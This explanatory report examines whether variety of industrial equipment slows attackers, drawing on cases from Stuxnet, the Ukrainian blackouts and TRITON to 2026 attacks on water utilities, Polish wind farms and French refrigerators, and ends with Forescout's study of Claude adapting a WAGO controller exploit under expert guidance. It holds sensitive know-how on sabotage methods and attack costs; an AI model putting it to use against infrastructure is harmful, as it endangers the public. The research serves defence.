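Norsk Hydro's Extruded Solutions division was running at 50 percent of capacity after the cyber attack, according to Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019). Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) put the division's main units at 70 to 80 percent and Building Systems almost at a standstill. By 5 April the main units had reached about 90 percent, although Norsk Hydro said they still relied on many workarounds that differed from plant to plant. The company estimated that the first full week cost it 300 to 350 million kroner, about $40 million, according to AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*.

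Norsk Hydro's *Operational and market update first quarter 2019* (2019) reports that Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes in the quarter, 8 percent less than a year earlier. The business had already planned to sell somewhat less. But two weeks at two-thirds of normal output would reduce a quarter's volume by about 5 percent, so the attack may account for more than half of the fall.

A smelter makes much the same metal every day, and staff who know the process well can keep it going by hand. An extrusion plant makes many different shapes to order, so even if its presses still work, its staff need to know which shape to make, in what length and for which customer. This difference fits the order in which Hydro's businesses recovered, but the company's figures don't prove that it was the cause, since the attack may also have reached more computers in Extruded Solutions.

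### Why production stops while the controllers work

Factories depend on office systems for more than orders. A scheduling system sets what each line makes next, a warehouse system locates the materials, and a login system lets staff use all of them. A plant that can't ship its products will eventually run out of space to store them. Managers may also stop a healthy line, as Renault did, because they don't know how far an intruder has got.

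Using different makes of programmable logic controller (PLC) gives a company little protection when software shared by all its plants fails. Suppose a company has ten plants, each with a different make of PLC, and schedules them all through one system. An attack on one make of PLC would stop one plant, but an attack on the scheduling system could stop all ten. The company would gain more from keeping printed orders and local copies of its schedules than from adding another make of PLC.

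WannaCry and NotPetya are strong evidence that one prepared method can disrupt many separately owned plants without being adapted to each one. But they provide almost no evidence about whether a mix of controllers would slow an attack on the controllers themselves. The PLCs at Renault and Merck kept working, as far as anyone has reported, because the malware didn't target them, so identical PLCs would probably have survived just as well. The recovery times come from companies that could wipe their computers and reinstall the software. Recovery could take much longer after an attack that damaged controllers or machinery.

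Factories still depend on office systems. Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computers after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and did not begin restarting its British factories until early October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that classifies such incidents, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Most of them were suppliers and dealers that the attackers had not attacked directly. They lost business, whatever software they ran, because their customer or supplier had stopped operating.

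## How much knowledge of one plant does physical sabotage need?

WannaCry stopped car factories, though its creators didn't need to know anything about making cars. An attacker who wants to wreck a machine through its controller, or spoil what it makes, has to learn far more, and much of that knowledge applies to only one plant.

### Controlling a PLC and controlling a process

An intruder who takes over the PLC on a water tank can run the pump at will, but that may not do much harm. An overflow pipe may carry off the extra water, or an operator may see the level rising and drive out to look. To do real damage, the intruder has to know which value in the controller represents the water level and what would stop an overflow.

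Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, call this knowledge process comprehension. They studied it on a small rig of tanks, valves and a pump, with Siemens and Schneider equipment. A controller refers to its sensors and valves by number. The engineers' copy of its program often explains the numbers, but a copy taken from the controller may not. Matching the numbers to real equipment is one of the most time-consuming parts of process comprehension. No single device on the rig held all the information.

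Hiding the effect takes even more work, because an intruder in an office network can erase log files but can't erase physical evidence such as a flooded floor. Unless the attacker wants an immediate effect, they must deceive the operators before they touch the process. On the rig, a remote monitoring station had its own level sensor, so it would still have shown the correct level if an attacker had falsified the reading on the local screen.

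Green and colleagues conclude that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than disruption that staff will notice at once. They also expect the attacker to have to learn the process again at each facility, even when moving from one waterworks to another, because plants of different sizes have different designs. A single small rig can show what sort of knowledge an attacker needs, but not how long an outsider would take to acquire it at a working plant.

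Some of the obstacles are physical. In *Consider the consequences*, a paper from the Idaho National Laboratory, Wyman recommends protecting the physical process as well as the computers. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller commands. An attacker who doesn't know about the valve may spend months planning an explosion that it would prevent.

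### Stuxnet

By the end of September 2010, Stuxnet had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to a report by the security firm Symantec summarised in MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilities* (2011). Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* reports that Symantec traced all these infections back to 10 machines. The attackers probably infected those 10 to reach their real target, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm would have had to arrive on something like a USB stick.

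On almost all those computers, Stuxnet sabotaged nothing because it targeted only Siemens controllers connected to a particular kind of frequency converter, a device that sets the speed of a motor. EBSCO's *Stuxnet (Computer Virus)* names the makers as Vacon of Finland and Fararo Paya of Iran. The equipment also had to match the way Natanz grouped its centrifuges. The worm could spread widely because so many computers ran Windows, but its destructive part suited perhaps one plant in the world. The attackers may have chosen such a narrow trigger to avoid wrecking machinery elsewhere, so it doesn't prove that a broader one was impossible.

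When Stuxnet found a match, it changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, and showed the operators old readings that looked normal. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes years of planning and simulation beforehand. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that intelligence was the main expense, because it takes spies to learn details that computers don't generally hold, such as how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges. By this account, the attackers probably spent far more than the attack cost Iran.

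Estimates of Stuxnet's damage rest mainly on inspectors' counts of centrifuges. Iran removed about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* finds the timing consistent with an Iranian official's account of a cyberattack. But centrifuges of this type often broke without sabotage. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* notes that outsiders don't know how many controllers the worm infected.

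Experts disagree even more about how much it delayed enrichment. The Belfer Center analysis puts the setback at less than three months. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, argues instead that the delay helped give diplomats time to reach the 2015 nuclear deal.

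Sceptics often point out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. This growth is weak evidence against Stuxnet having caused a short delay. At the average rate over those five years, three months of enrichment comes to about 370 kilograms, and a loss of that size would hardly show in the totals. The figures do make a delay of years hard to believe. Stuxnet probably broke a lot of centrifuges and delayed Iran's enrichment by a few months at most.

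Saboteurs can also disrupt an industrial programme without taking over its controllers. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) describes malware that falsified mathematical results. Its makers would have needed to understand the engineers' calculations, but not necessarily the layout of any plant.

### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They used remote access to operate the companies' own control software by hand and disconnected about 30 substations, while staff watched the cursors move on their screens. They also wiped computers and jammed the telephone lines to slow the recovery.

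*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) dates the start of the operation to May 2014, 19 months before the attack. The hackers took about five months to get from the office computers to the control systems, and another 14 to learn to operate the equipment. Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* mentions six months of studying how the operators worked, and may be counting only part of that period. The hackers prepared at three companies at once, so calendar time is a poor measure of the work each site required.

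Employees restored power within six hours by switching to manual control, which their Soviet-era equipment still allowed. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, rates the effect on the national power system as low. Maschmeyer puts the lost electricity at about 0.015 percent of a day's consumption.

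A year later the same group, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv with purpose-built malware, CRASHOVERRIDE. The malware could send switching commands by itself in several protocols used by grid equipment. In *CRASHOVERRIDE*, Slowik (2018) notes that this "codifies specialist knowledge in software" and lets attackers expand an operation. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017) describes the malware as a framework for attacking grids in other countries too.

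The reusable tool caused a shorter outage. Ukraine's grid company had learned from the 2015 attack and restored the power by hand in 75 minutes. The attack cut off 202.9 megawatts, enough to supply about 600,000 Ukrainian households by Maschmeyer's calculation. That comes to roughly 750,000 household-hours without power, compared with up to 1.4 million in 2015.

The attackers probably wanted to do much more. According to SecurityWeek, Slowik believes they meant to disable the relays that protect equipment from excess current, so that restoring the power would damage the grid and prolong the outage. Mistakes in the code made this part of the plan fail. The attackers also reached fewer of the utility's control systems than they intended, and the equipment could not interpret some of the malware's messages because the malware used the wrong addresses. A rehearsal on the same equipment with the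 same configuration might have revealed such mistakes.

Maschmeyer's figure of 31 months of preparation for the second attack counts from May 2014, so it includes all the work for the first attack, which came only 12 months earlier. Slowik found no definite sign of the intruders in the Kyiv network before October 2016, about two months before the blackout, although they may have been there earlier without leaving traces. If they arrived in October, their work inside the company took only about two months, but they already knew how grids operate and had most of their tool.

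### TRITON

In 2017, intruders used malware called TRITON against the safety controllers at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia, which are separate from the controllers that run the process. Disabling the safety controllers doesn't cause an accident by itself, but it removes the barrier that would stop one. According to E&E News, the intruders had also got into the ordinary control system, and investigators feared explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

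The preparation took more than a year. McMillan's *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* cites an estimate by Marina Krotofil, who helped coin the term process comprehension, that coding began in June 2016 after months of research. The finished tool suited one model of Schneider's Triconex safety controller running one firmware version. According to Arabian Reseller's *US Charges Four Russian Cyber Attackers Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the American indictment of a Russian programmer describes him studying the refinery's safety logs, the results of past safety exercises and the planned response. He seems to have obtained much of this detailed knowledge of the plant from its own network.

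The attackers' knowledge of the plant still wasn't enough. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* (2022), the malware caused a fault that made the safety system shut down the refinery's operations twice. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to a failed check on the controllers' code. The designers had built the system to stop the process whenever it detected a fault in itself, so the attackers' mistake led to a safe shutdown.

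That mistake exposed the attackers. Investigators found the malware, Schneider learned of a flaw it hadn't known about, and the security firm FireEye publicly linked the attack to a research institute in Moscow. But an error in an unfamiliar system exposes attackers only if the defenders investigate it properly, and the first shutdown, in June, had not given these attackers away. Schneider's specialists took a controller back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The intruders stayed in the network until August, when six safety controllers shut down, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*. The Ukrainian distributors had likewise discovered their intruders months before the 2015 blackout and done nothing.

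A much simpler measure would have protected the controllers. The intruders could overwrite only those that staff had left switched to "program" mode.

### Is sabotage always slow?

The preparation times look like strong support for the view that variety between plants protects them.

| Operation | Preparation | Physical or economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | about 5 years | perhaps 1,000 centrifuges broken |
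| Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | power cuts of up to 6 hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | 31 months, including the 2015 attack | a power cut of 75 minutes |
| TRITON | more than a year | two shutdowns, the second for over a week |
| NotPetya | 6 months | about 0.5% off Ukraine's GDP for 2017 |

Maschmeyer, who supplies most of these figures, argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, where improving one tends to weaken the others. NotPetya was fast and very destructive, but the attackers lost control of it. Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, agrees that these difficulties are real but objects that operations can hit many systems at once and that their effects add up. Aanonsen also quotes Healey's argument that states have held back because the stakes were low, and might attempt more damaging attacks in a serious war.

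Five operations are a small sample, and the four aimed at industrial equipment were pioneering work by governments, which usually takes longer than later attempts. Some successful sabotage may never have been recognised. At Natanz, managers at first blamed their own staff for the broken centrifuges. Failed projects that never left the laboratory are also missing from the sample, so it could be biased in either direction.

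An attacker can also save time by stealing the knowledge. A project file, the engineers' annotated copy of a controller's program, is usually stored on a Windows workstation or backup server, where Green and colleagues say ordinary hacking tools can reach it. Intruders stole such files in 2026. Common interfaces that pass labelled readings between brands of equipment can also save an intruder much of the work of matching numbers to valves. The Belfer Center's claim that the vital details are generally not in computers is therefore probably truer of a secret enrichment plant than of a waterworks, whose contractors need good documentation. Even there, a project file may not record that a valve sticks or that an operator checks the tank every morning.

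Plants also use many copies of the same equipment. Natanz had thousands of centrifuges in similar groups, so the attackers could use one method of destruction repeatedly. Factories buy compressors, boilers and water-treatment units as standard packages, and someone who has learned how to damage one has learned something about every copy. How much of that knowledge carries over depends on the installation, because the same compressor may have different alarms and a different job at the next site. TRITON's operators apparently hoped to reuse their experience. In 2018 they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried to hack the company that owned them. They failed to get in, so it is unknown whether what they had learned in Saudi Arabia would have worked there.

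Attackers also carry knowledge from one attack to the next in their tools. The group behind the Ukrainian blackouts returned in 2022 with a new version of its malware. In 2017, Dragos thought the original could attack several electrical sites at once and cause a few days of outages, but that physically damaging equipment on a large scale would be very hard. If that is right, a tool can make it much easier to switch off equipment at a second site without making it much easier to destroy it.

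### What an attacker can do without understanding the process

Many of the results an attacker might want don't require precise sabotage.

| Intended result | Knowledge of the process needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lock operators out | almost none | American water utilities, 2026 |
| Stop production for days | little | Norsk Hydro, 2019 |
| Cut power for some hours | how operators switch circuits | Ukraine, 2015 |
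| Destroy chosen machines | detailed | Stuxnet |
| Spoil a product without anyone noticing | detailed, including the quality tests | none of these attacks |
| Cause an accident despite the safety system | detailed, including the safety system | TRITON, which failed |

Attacks that take less knowledge of a plant can do more harm to the victim than those that take the most. TRITON's accidental shutdowns would have been enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop the refinery, and NotPetya did far more economic harm than either blackout without touching a power station. Attackers who want only crude disruption can also spend their time on more brands of equipment instead of the details of one plant. The Iranian-linked campaign against exposed controllers had expanded from one maker's products to several by December 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign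 Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026).

Crude disruption can occasionally cause physical damage too, because stopping some processes suddenly can damage the equipment. In 2014 Germany's information security agency described an attack on a steelworks in which control failures prevented staff from shutting down a blast furnace properly, causing massive damage to the plant. The agency said the intruders had detailed knowledge of industrial controls, but it isn't clear that they meant to damage the furnace. An attacker who disrupts a hundred plants without knowing how each one works might ruin equipment at a few, but couldn't choose which.

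## Can one method disable many plants at once?

Between October 2023 and January 2024, intruders broke into at least 75 controllers made by one Israeli company, Unitronics. Tenable reports that the controllers were in the United States, Israel, Britain and Ireland. All of them were exposed to the internet and still had default passwords, so the intruders had almost nothing new to learn at each site.

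### The Unitronics campaign

The intruders called themselves CyberAv3ngers. An advisory from IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime, links them to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and quotes the message they left on operators' screens, in which they declared all Israeli-made equipment a target. They chose this brand of controller for political reasons. Waterworks with other makes escaped because the group wasn't looking for them, so their escape doesn't show that they were harder to attack.

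The best-known victim was the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa in Pennsylvania, where the intruders reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. Sophos considers the campaign global and probably opportunistic. The Cyber Post reports that the authority took the system offline and ran it by hand, and that CISA knew of no risk to the water. In Ireland, about 180 homes in County Mayo had no water for two days, the Western People newspaper reported.

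Victims' reports are better evidence of these effects than CyberAv3ngers' own posts. *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) notes that the group had earlier claimed attacks on Israeli infrastructure that never took place.

### Water systems in at least 12 states

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities. Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, lost its computer controls, and its well and treatment plant stopped. Public works crews restarted the plant in about two hours. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, disconnected equipment on mobile networks at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations to stop the attack, and crews ran the system by hand. Maple Plain declared a local emergency so it could call on more help. State officials reported no effect on drinking water quality anywhere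 in Minnesota.

The most serious known effect was a drop in water pressure at the Clayton County Water Authority, near Atlanta, Georgia. The authority advised its 300,000 customers to boil their water, because low pressure can let contaminated water seep into the pipes. It restored service within hours. Another Georgia utility, Columbus Water Works, detected an intrusion that didn't affect its drinking water, and Michigan confirmed suspicious activity at nine municipal systems. Tenable notes that ABC News and CBS News had counted at least 12 affected states by early August, up from seven in a federal notice of 30 July.

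In that notice, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency mentioned flooding as well as lost pressure, and named Rockwell's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers as the targets. On the same day, CISA reported that some utilities had been operating by hand for extended periods, so some disruptions lasted longer than Braham's two hours.

All these utilities presumably faced much the same method, which locked operators out of their controllers, but the results ranged from nothing noticeable to a warning for 300,000 people. The results depended on what each controller was doing at the time, how much water was in the tanks and how quickly staff took over.

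### Who attacked the water systems?

The federal notice of 30 July did not say who was responsible. A day later, US and state officials told reporters that Iranian hackers probably were, according to SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026). In *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Musheno (2026) called the attacks Iranian and "months in the making". In December, Geller (2026) treated CyberAv3ngers as the group behind them in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*.

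Much of the public evidence is circumstantial. The United States and Iran had been at war since February, and the attacks began four days after the government updated a warning about Iranian-affiliated intruders in American controllers. The method doesn't identify the group, because more than 60 allied hacktivist groups have copied CyberAv3ngers' techniques, by Tenable's count. The US Treasury sanctioned Iranian hackers in August over infrastructure breaches, but *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (The Hacker News, 2026) links them to the intelligence ministry, which is separate from the Revolutionary Guards. Iranian involvement in the July attacks is likely, but it is less certain which group carried them out.

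### Old controllers that were also alike

Rockwell introduced the MicroLogix 1100 in the mid-2000s and the 1400 a few years later. It no longer sells the 1400 and only partly supports it, as Censys noted in April. Because Rockwell sold these controllers for many years, some of the units the attackers locked may have been fairly new, but the designs are old enough to count as legacy equipment.

The attacks therefore show that old equipment can be vulnerable to a mass attack. These controllers were old, but they were also common, nearly identical and connected to the internet.

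The attacks also don't fit the simplest version of the monoculture argument, in which a flaw in shared software endangers everyone who runs it. The attackers didn't need a flaw, and most owners of the same controllers seem to have escaped. States have counted or named a little over 40 victims, while Cheek estimates that 1,600 to 2,100 American installations with Rockwell equipment were exposed. The comparison is rough because many of those installations have other Rockwell models or aren't waterworks, and some victims haven't come forward. Owners who had kept identical controllers off the internet were safe from this method without changing brands.

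The July attacks are still strong evidence that one method can disrupt many separately owned plants with little adjustment. They are weaker evidence that the method worked because the plants shared a product, since the attackers may never have tried other exposed brands.

The federal warning that preceded the July attacks describes a much more careful attack. The government first published the warning on 7 April, about Rockwell controllers. *Iranian Hackers Target Siemens and Schneider Industrial Systems* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the update of 22 July added those two manufacturers. At one American victim, the intruders had disabled a safety shutdown and alarms, so unsafe conditions could develop without alerting the operators (IOActive, 2026). They left the controller's normal program in place and falsified the operators' displays. This required knowledge of that plant's own program,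 which may be why the warning describes it at only one victim, while the lockouts spread to dozens of utilities within days.

### Adding a product family every month

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, produced *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) with Siemens. The report traces the servers that CyberAv3ngers used against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The group spent about 18 months setting up these servers.

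IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises the study's account of one server in Switzerland, which gained tools for another industrial product family roughly every month from March to June 2026. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) also lists the additions. The first was a tool for finding equipment that uses the cross-brand standard OPC UA. The second supported a protocol that Siemens controllers use, the third supported one common on Rockwell equipment, and the fourth was a gateway to the supervisory systems above the controllers. Only the second and third were each mainly for one brand.

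The intruders probably used the makers' own engineering software and needed no custom malware. Siemens found no previously unknown flaws in its products. Siemens has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the government's account, in which the cause was exposed and badly configured equipment. Engineering software saves an attacker most of the reverse engineering that Forescout's researchers had to do, because the maker has already worked out how to communicate with the controller and has written manuals.

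The monthly pace gives a loose upper limit on the time needed to learn a platform. If one person had worked full time on each addition, a product family would have taken about 160 hours, not far below the 200 hours assumed in the earlier example of 1,000 plants. The true figure is probably much lower, since installing commercial software rarely takes a month. Using many brands would then still slow the attacker, but by much less. If it took 20 hours to learn a platform well enough to lock its owners out, and two hours to attack each plant, spreading the 1,000 plants over 50 platforms would raise the attacker's total from 2,020 to 3,000 hours. That is an increase of 49 percent, compared with 445 percent at 200 hours per platform.

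The evidence from one server is limited. Iranian-affiliated intruders were already disrupting Rockwell controllers in March, apparently before this server had its Rockwell tools, so its history doesn't show when the group learned to work with each brand. Having a tool for communicating with a controller also doesn't show that anybody used it successfully. According to Anomali (2026), a separate federal advisory in August described AI-written tools aimed at Siemens controllers, so the group's methods were also changing.

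The group also reduced the work of finding targets. On one day in November 2025, nine of its servers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations. It had more than 65 servers in all, many of them copies of one master installation. This saved it from setting up each server separately, but it also created a weakness, because the copies shared an unusual identifying mark that defenders can now use to recognise them.

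### Refrigerators in France

On 11 and 12 October 2026, intruders took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops. They raised the temperatures in the middle of the night and spoiled food worth millions of dollars (McLaughlin and Rosman, *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks*, 2026). Some shops had to throw away all their perishable food (Al-Monitor, *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*, 2026). France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and The Hacker News links the attack to CyberAv3ngers. Iranian officials called the accusation "baseless and biased" (ABC News, *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France*, 2026).

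Shops aren't factories, but this case is closer than the American ones to deliberate physical sabotage at many sites. The intruders meant to ruin a product and did so at many shops almost simultaneously. They could do this because refrigerators do the same job everywhere, and anyone knows that warm food spoils. Even if the shops had used several makes of controller, knowing how to do damage in one shop would have been enough for all of them. The nearest industrial equivalents are cold stores and other standard installations, where the process varies much less than between chemical plants.

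### Wind and solar farms in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. They struck the unmanned substations that connect the farms to the grid. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes the attack as purely destructive.

| Equipment | Where it was | What the attackers did |
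|---|---|---|
| Fortinet firewall and remote-access device | every affected farm | used it to get in, then erased its settings |
| Moxa converters for older equipment | every affected farm | reset them and locked the owners out |
| Hitachi remote terminal units | most farms | corrupted the firmware so they could not start |
| Mikronika controllers | some farms | deleted their files |
| Hitachi protection relays | two cases | deleted essential files, disabling the relays |
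| Windows operator PCs with Mikronika software | some farms | wiped their data |

A remote terminal unit passes readings and commands between a distant site and the grid operator. Once these units failed, the operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers' access also created a risk of interrupting generation, but that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

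The farms' mix of equipment gave them little protection. The attackers had prepared for both makes of controller. The Hitachi units ran four firmware versions, but the differences didn't matter because the attackers replaced the firmware, apparently with the same corrupted version at every site. For an attacker exploiting a flaw, the four versions would count as four platforms. Newer versions could check that firmware was genuine, but none of the owners had turned the check on.

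The farms' most dangerous shared weakness was probably the way their installers had set them up. Many devices still had default passwords, and companies in the industry often reuse accounts at several sites. Some operator PCs survived because they had a different administrator password, and the attackers tried and failed to get into them. Changing a password costs almost nothing, and it protected those PCs better than using a different make of controller protected the substations.

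The attack was at least partly automated, and the automation seems to have been fairly crude. It worked through the devices in order and stopped after a failure. One unfamiliar machine could therefore have saved several others, although a better program would skip it.

On the same day, a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers came under attack. The intruders had been in its network for months, and their wiper had started on more than 100 computers when security software stopped it. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely overlapped with that of a group known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly, which US prosecutors link to Russia's FSB security service.

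### One plant that took a week

A smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents lost its steam turbine and water treatment system that day. Staff at first blamed maintenance contractors. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders' path from a wind farm into the plant through a private mobile network that the electricity distributor ran for equipment at both sites. The network let devices at separate companies communicate directly, and most of the organisations using it had probably never considered one another a risk. The investigators found that this arrangement is common in Poland and believe it is common in other countries.

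The attackers spent about a week studying the plant's network before they acted. They stopped three generations of Siemens controllers and locked them with passwords. They also disabled Moxa equipment the same way they had at the farms, so part of their method worked at both kinds of plant. But they failed to connect to the plant's Schneider motor drives, probably because they hadn't finished studying them. This is one of the few documented cases in which unfamiliar equipment stopped, at least for a morning, a capable attacker.

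The staff began repairs while the intruders were still in the network. They reset the Siemens controllers and reloaded saved copies of the programs, and customers kept their heat and electricity throughout. The attack stopped the turbine, but the backups made the outage short.

### How much of each sector did attackers reach?

The shares below are rough, because the sectors include sites of very different sizes.

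| Campaign | Sites or devices reached | Approximate share | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitronics, 2023 | at least 75 devices | under 0.1% of US water systems, even if all had been American | none reported |
| US water, July 2026 | more than 40 systems counted or named | about 3% in Minnesota, under 0.1% nationally | none reported |
| French shops, October 2026 | about 700 | perhaps a fifth of the shops in two chains | spoiled food |
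| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | at least 30 | at most about 3% | destroyed control equipment |

The Minnesota figure compares about 30 communities with a little under 1,000 community water systems. The Polish figure is based on a total of well over 1,000 wind installations. Many of these are single turbines, so the attackers reached a larger share of generating capacity than of sites. The French estimate assumes that all 700 shops belonged to the two chains named in press reports, Intermarché and Coopérative U, which together have more than 3,000 shops.

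Counting sites can also misrepresent the harm, because one large utility can matter more than all the small towns together. Clayton County's authority, for example, has about 175 times as many customers as Braham has residents. An attacker who targets any exposed system will mostly find small sites, because large utilities are more likely to have staff who look for exposed connections.

None of the American or Polish attacks both stopped a service at dozens of sites and destroyed the equipment needed to restart it. In the United States, people lost water pressure for hours, but the controllers still worked once staff regained access to them. The Polish farms lost some devices for good, according to SecurityWeek, but the electricity kept flowing. The attackers there may have had enough access to try to do both.

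## How far does AI cut the cost of attacking each different machine?

The security company Forescout, which ran the OT:ICEFALL project, tested in 2026 whether AI could adapt an attack on one controller to work on another. Its researchers already had an exploit for the 750-852, a controller from the German firm WAGO, and asked Anthropic's Claude to make it work on a related model, the 750-831. Claude succeeded with a lot of expert help, then wrecked the controller when the researchers asked it to do more. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the results on 1 September.

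### From one WAGO controller to another

Both models contain the Nucleus networking software, and the exploit uses a flaw in it. But an exploit of this kind also depends on how each model arranges its memory, so it has to be adapted to work on the other model. The experiment therefore measured the work that remains after somebody else has found and explained a flaw in a shared component.

Claude had the old exploit, a copy of the second controller's firmware, the controller itself and ordinary tools for analysing software. It didn't have the source code and couldn't look inside the running controller. A researcher worked alongside Claude.

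Forescout began with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one session, Claude found what may be a separate, unknown flaw, which the researchers set aside. In another, it misread the firmware and wrote an exploit that didn't work, though its notes helped in the next session. Claude then managed to crash the controller. Taking control of it was much harder, and several sessions hit the limit on how much text the model can process at once.

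The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model with a context window five times as large. They told it to ask for help when it was unsure and pointed it to the faulty part of the firmware. Most of the remaining time went on an obstacle that the first controller didn't have. Once Claude and a researcher got past it, Claude took 12 minutes to go from a first harmless test to two working demonstrations.

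This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time over several days and cost $535.74 in fees, excluding the earlier sessions and the researcher's pay. Forescout then asked Claude to extend the exploit into a program to control the PLC remotely. One of Claude's attempts permanently ruined the controller by overwriting memory it needed.

Forescout accepts that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without breaking the PLC. The experiment is therefore no evidence that AI has made it cheaper for skilled people to adapt an exploit to a new platform. AI may have made this possible for people without the skill, but Forescout didn't test that, because an expert guided Claude.

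Whether the ruined controller counts as a failure depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker planning crude disruption might be content with a controller that crashes or never starts again, and Claude produced the crash early, with much less trouble than it had taking control. Precise sabotage needs reliable control. In earlier research, Forescout used the same flaw in a scenario where an attacker overrides a movable bridge's safety system, and getting that far took a great deal of expertise. AI will probably make unfamiliar controllers easy to break before it makes them easy to control.

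### What would fifty adaptations cost?

Repeating the final stage for 50 platforms, at $535.74 each, would cost an attacker about $27,000 in fees. The sessions would take 427 hours in total, or about 18 days if run one after another and about 8.5 hours if all 50 ran at once.

The earlier example of 1,000 plants assumed 200 hours of work for each platform, or 10,000 hours for 50. The table shows how much longer the whole campaign takes when the plants are spread over 50 platforms instead of one, first at 200 hours per platform and then at 8.5.

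| Hours of work at each plant | Increase at 200 hours per platform | Increase at 8.5 hours per platform |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 445% | 21% |
| 10 | 96% | 4% |
| 500 | 2% | under 0.1% |

If each platform takes 8.5 hours, variety of brand hardly delays an attacker, even in the simplest campaign. But the percentages depend on the ratio between the time spent on each platform and the time spent at each plant, and AI could reduce both. If it also cut the work at each plant from two hours to five minutes, a campaign against 50 platforms would again take more than five times as long as with one. It would take about 510 hours instead of 12,000, however, so variety could still multiply the attacker's work while leaving the total small.

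This calculation probably overstates how useful AI was in 2026. It compares adapting an existing exploit with the 200 hours assumed for learning a platform from scratch. The two WAGO controllers are closely related and have the same faulty component, and Forescout understood the flaw thoroughly before Claude began. If a real attacker faced 50 platforms, many of them wouldn't contain Nucleus, and the attacker would need a different flaw for those, or a way in that doesn't depend on a flaw.

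The expert's time and the hardware could each cost more than the $27,000 in AI fees. To use assumed figures, if each of the 50 adaptations took 20 hours from someone who earns $100 an hour, the wages would be $100,000, almost four times the fees. The attacker would also need 50 controllers, which at $1,000 each would add $50,000, before replacing any that Claude destroyed. Some discontinued models are hard to find at any price.

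The failure rate is also unknown, because Forescout reported only one adaptation, which succeeded. If half of such attempts failed, each success would cost about twice as much.

The sum could be too high for several reasons. Notes from one session helped the next, so the fiftieth adaptation should be easier than the first. Forescout also didn't use the strongest models available, and Claude's work after the main obstacle took minutes. Attackers often don't need an exploit, because so much equipment carries out any valid command. Forescout expects attackers to prefer these easier methods for now, which took little work to adapt to each platform even before AI.

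### What stronger models have done

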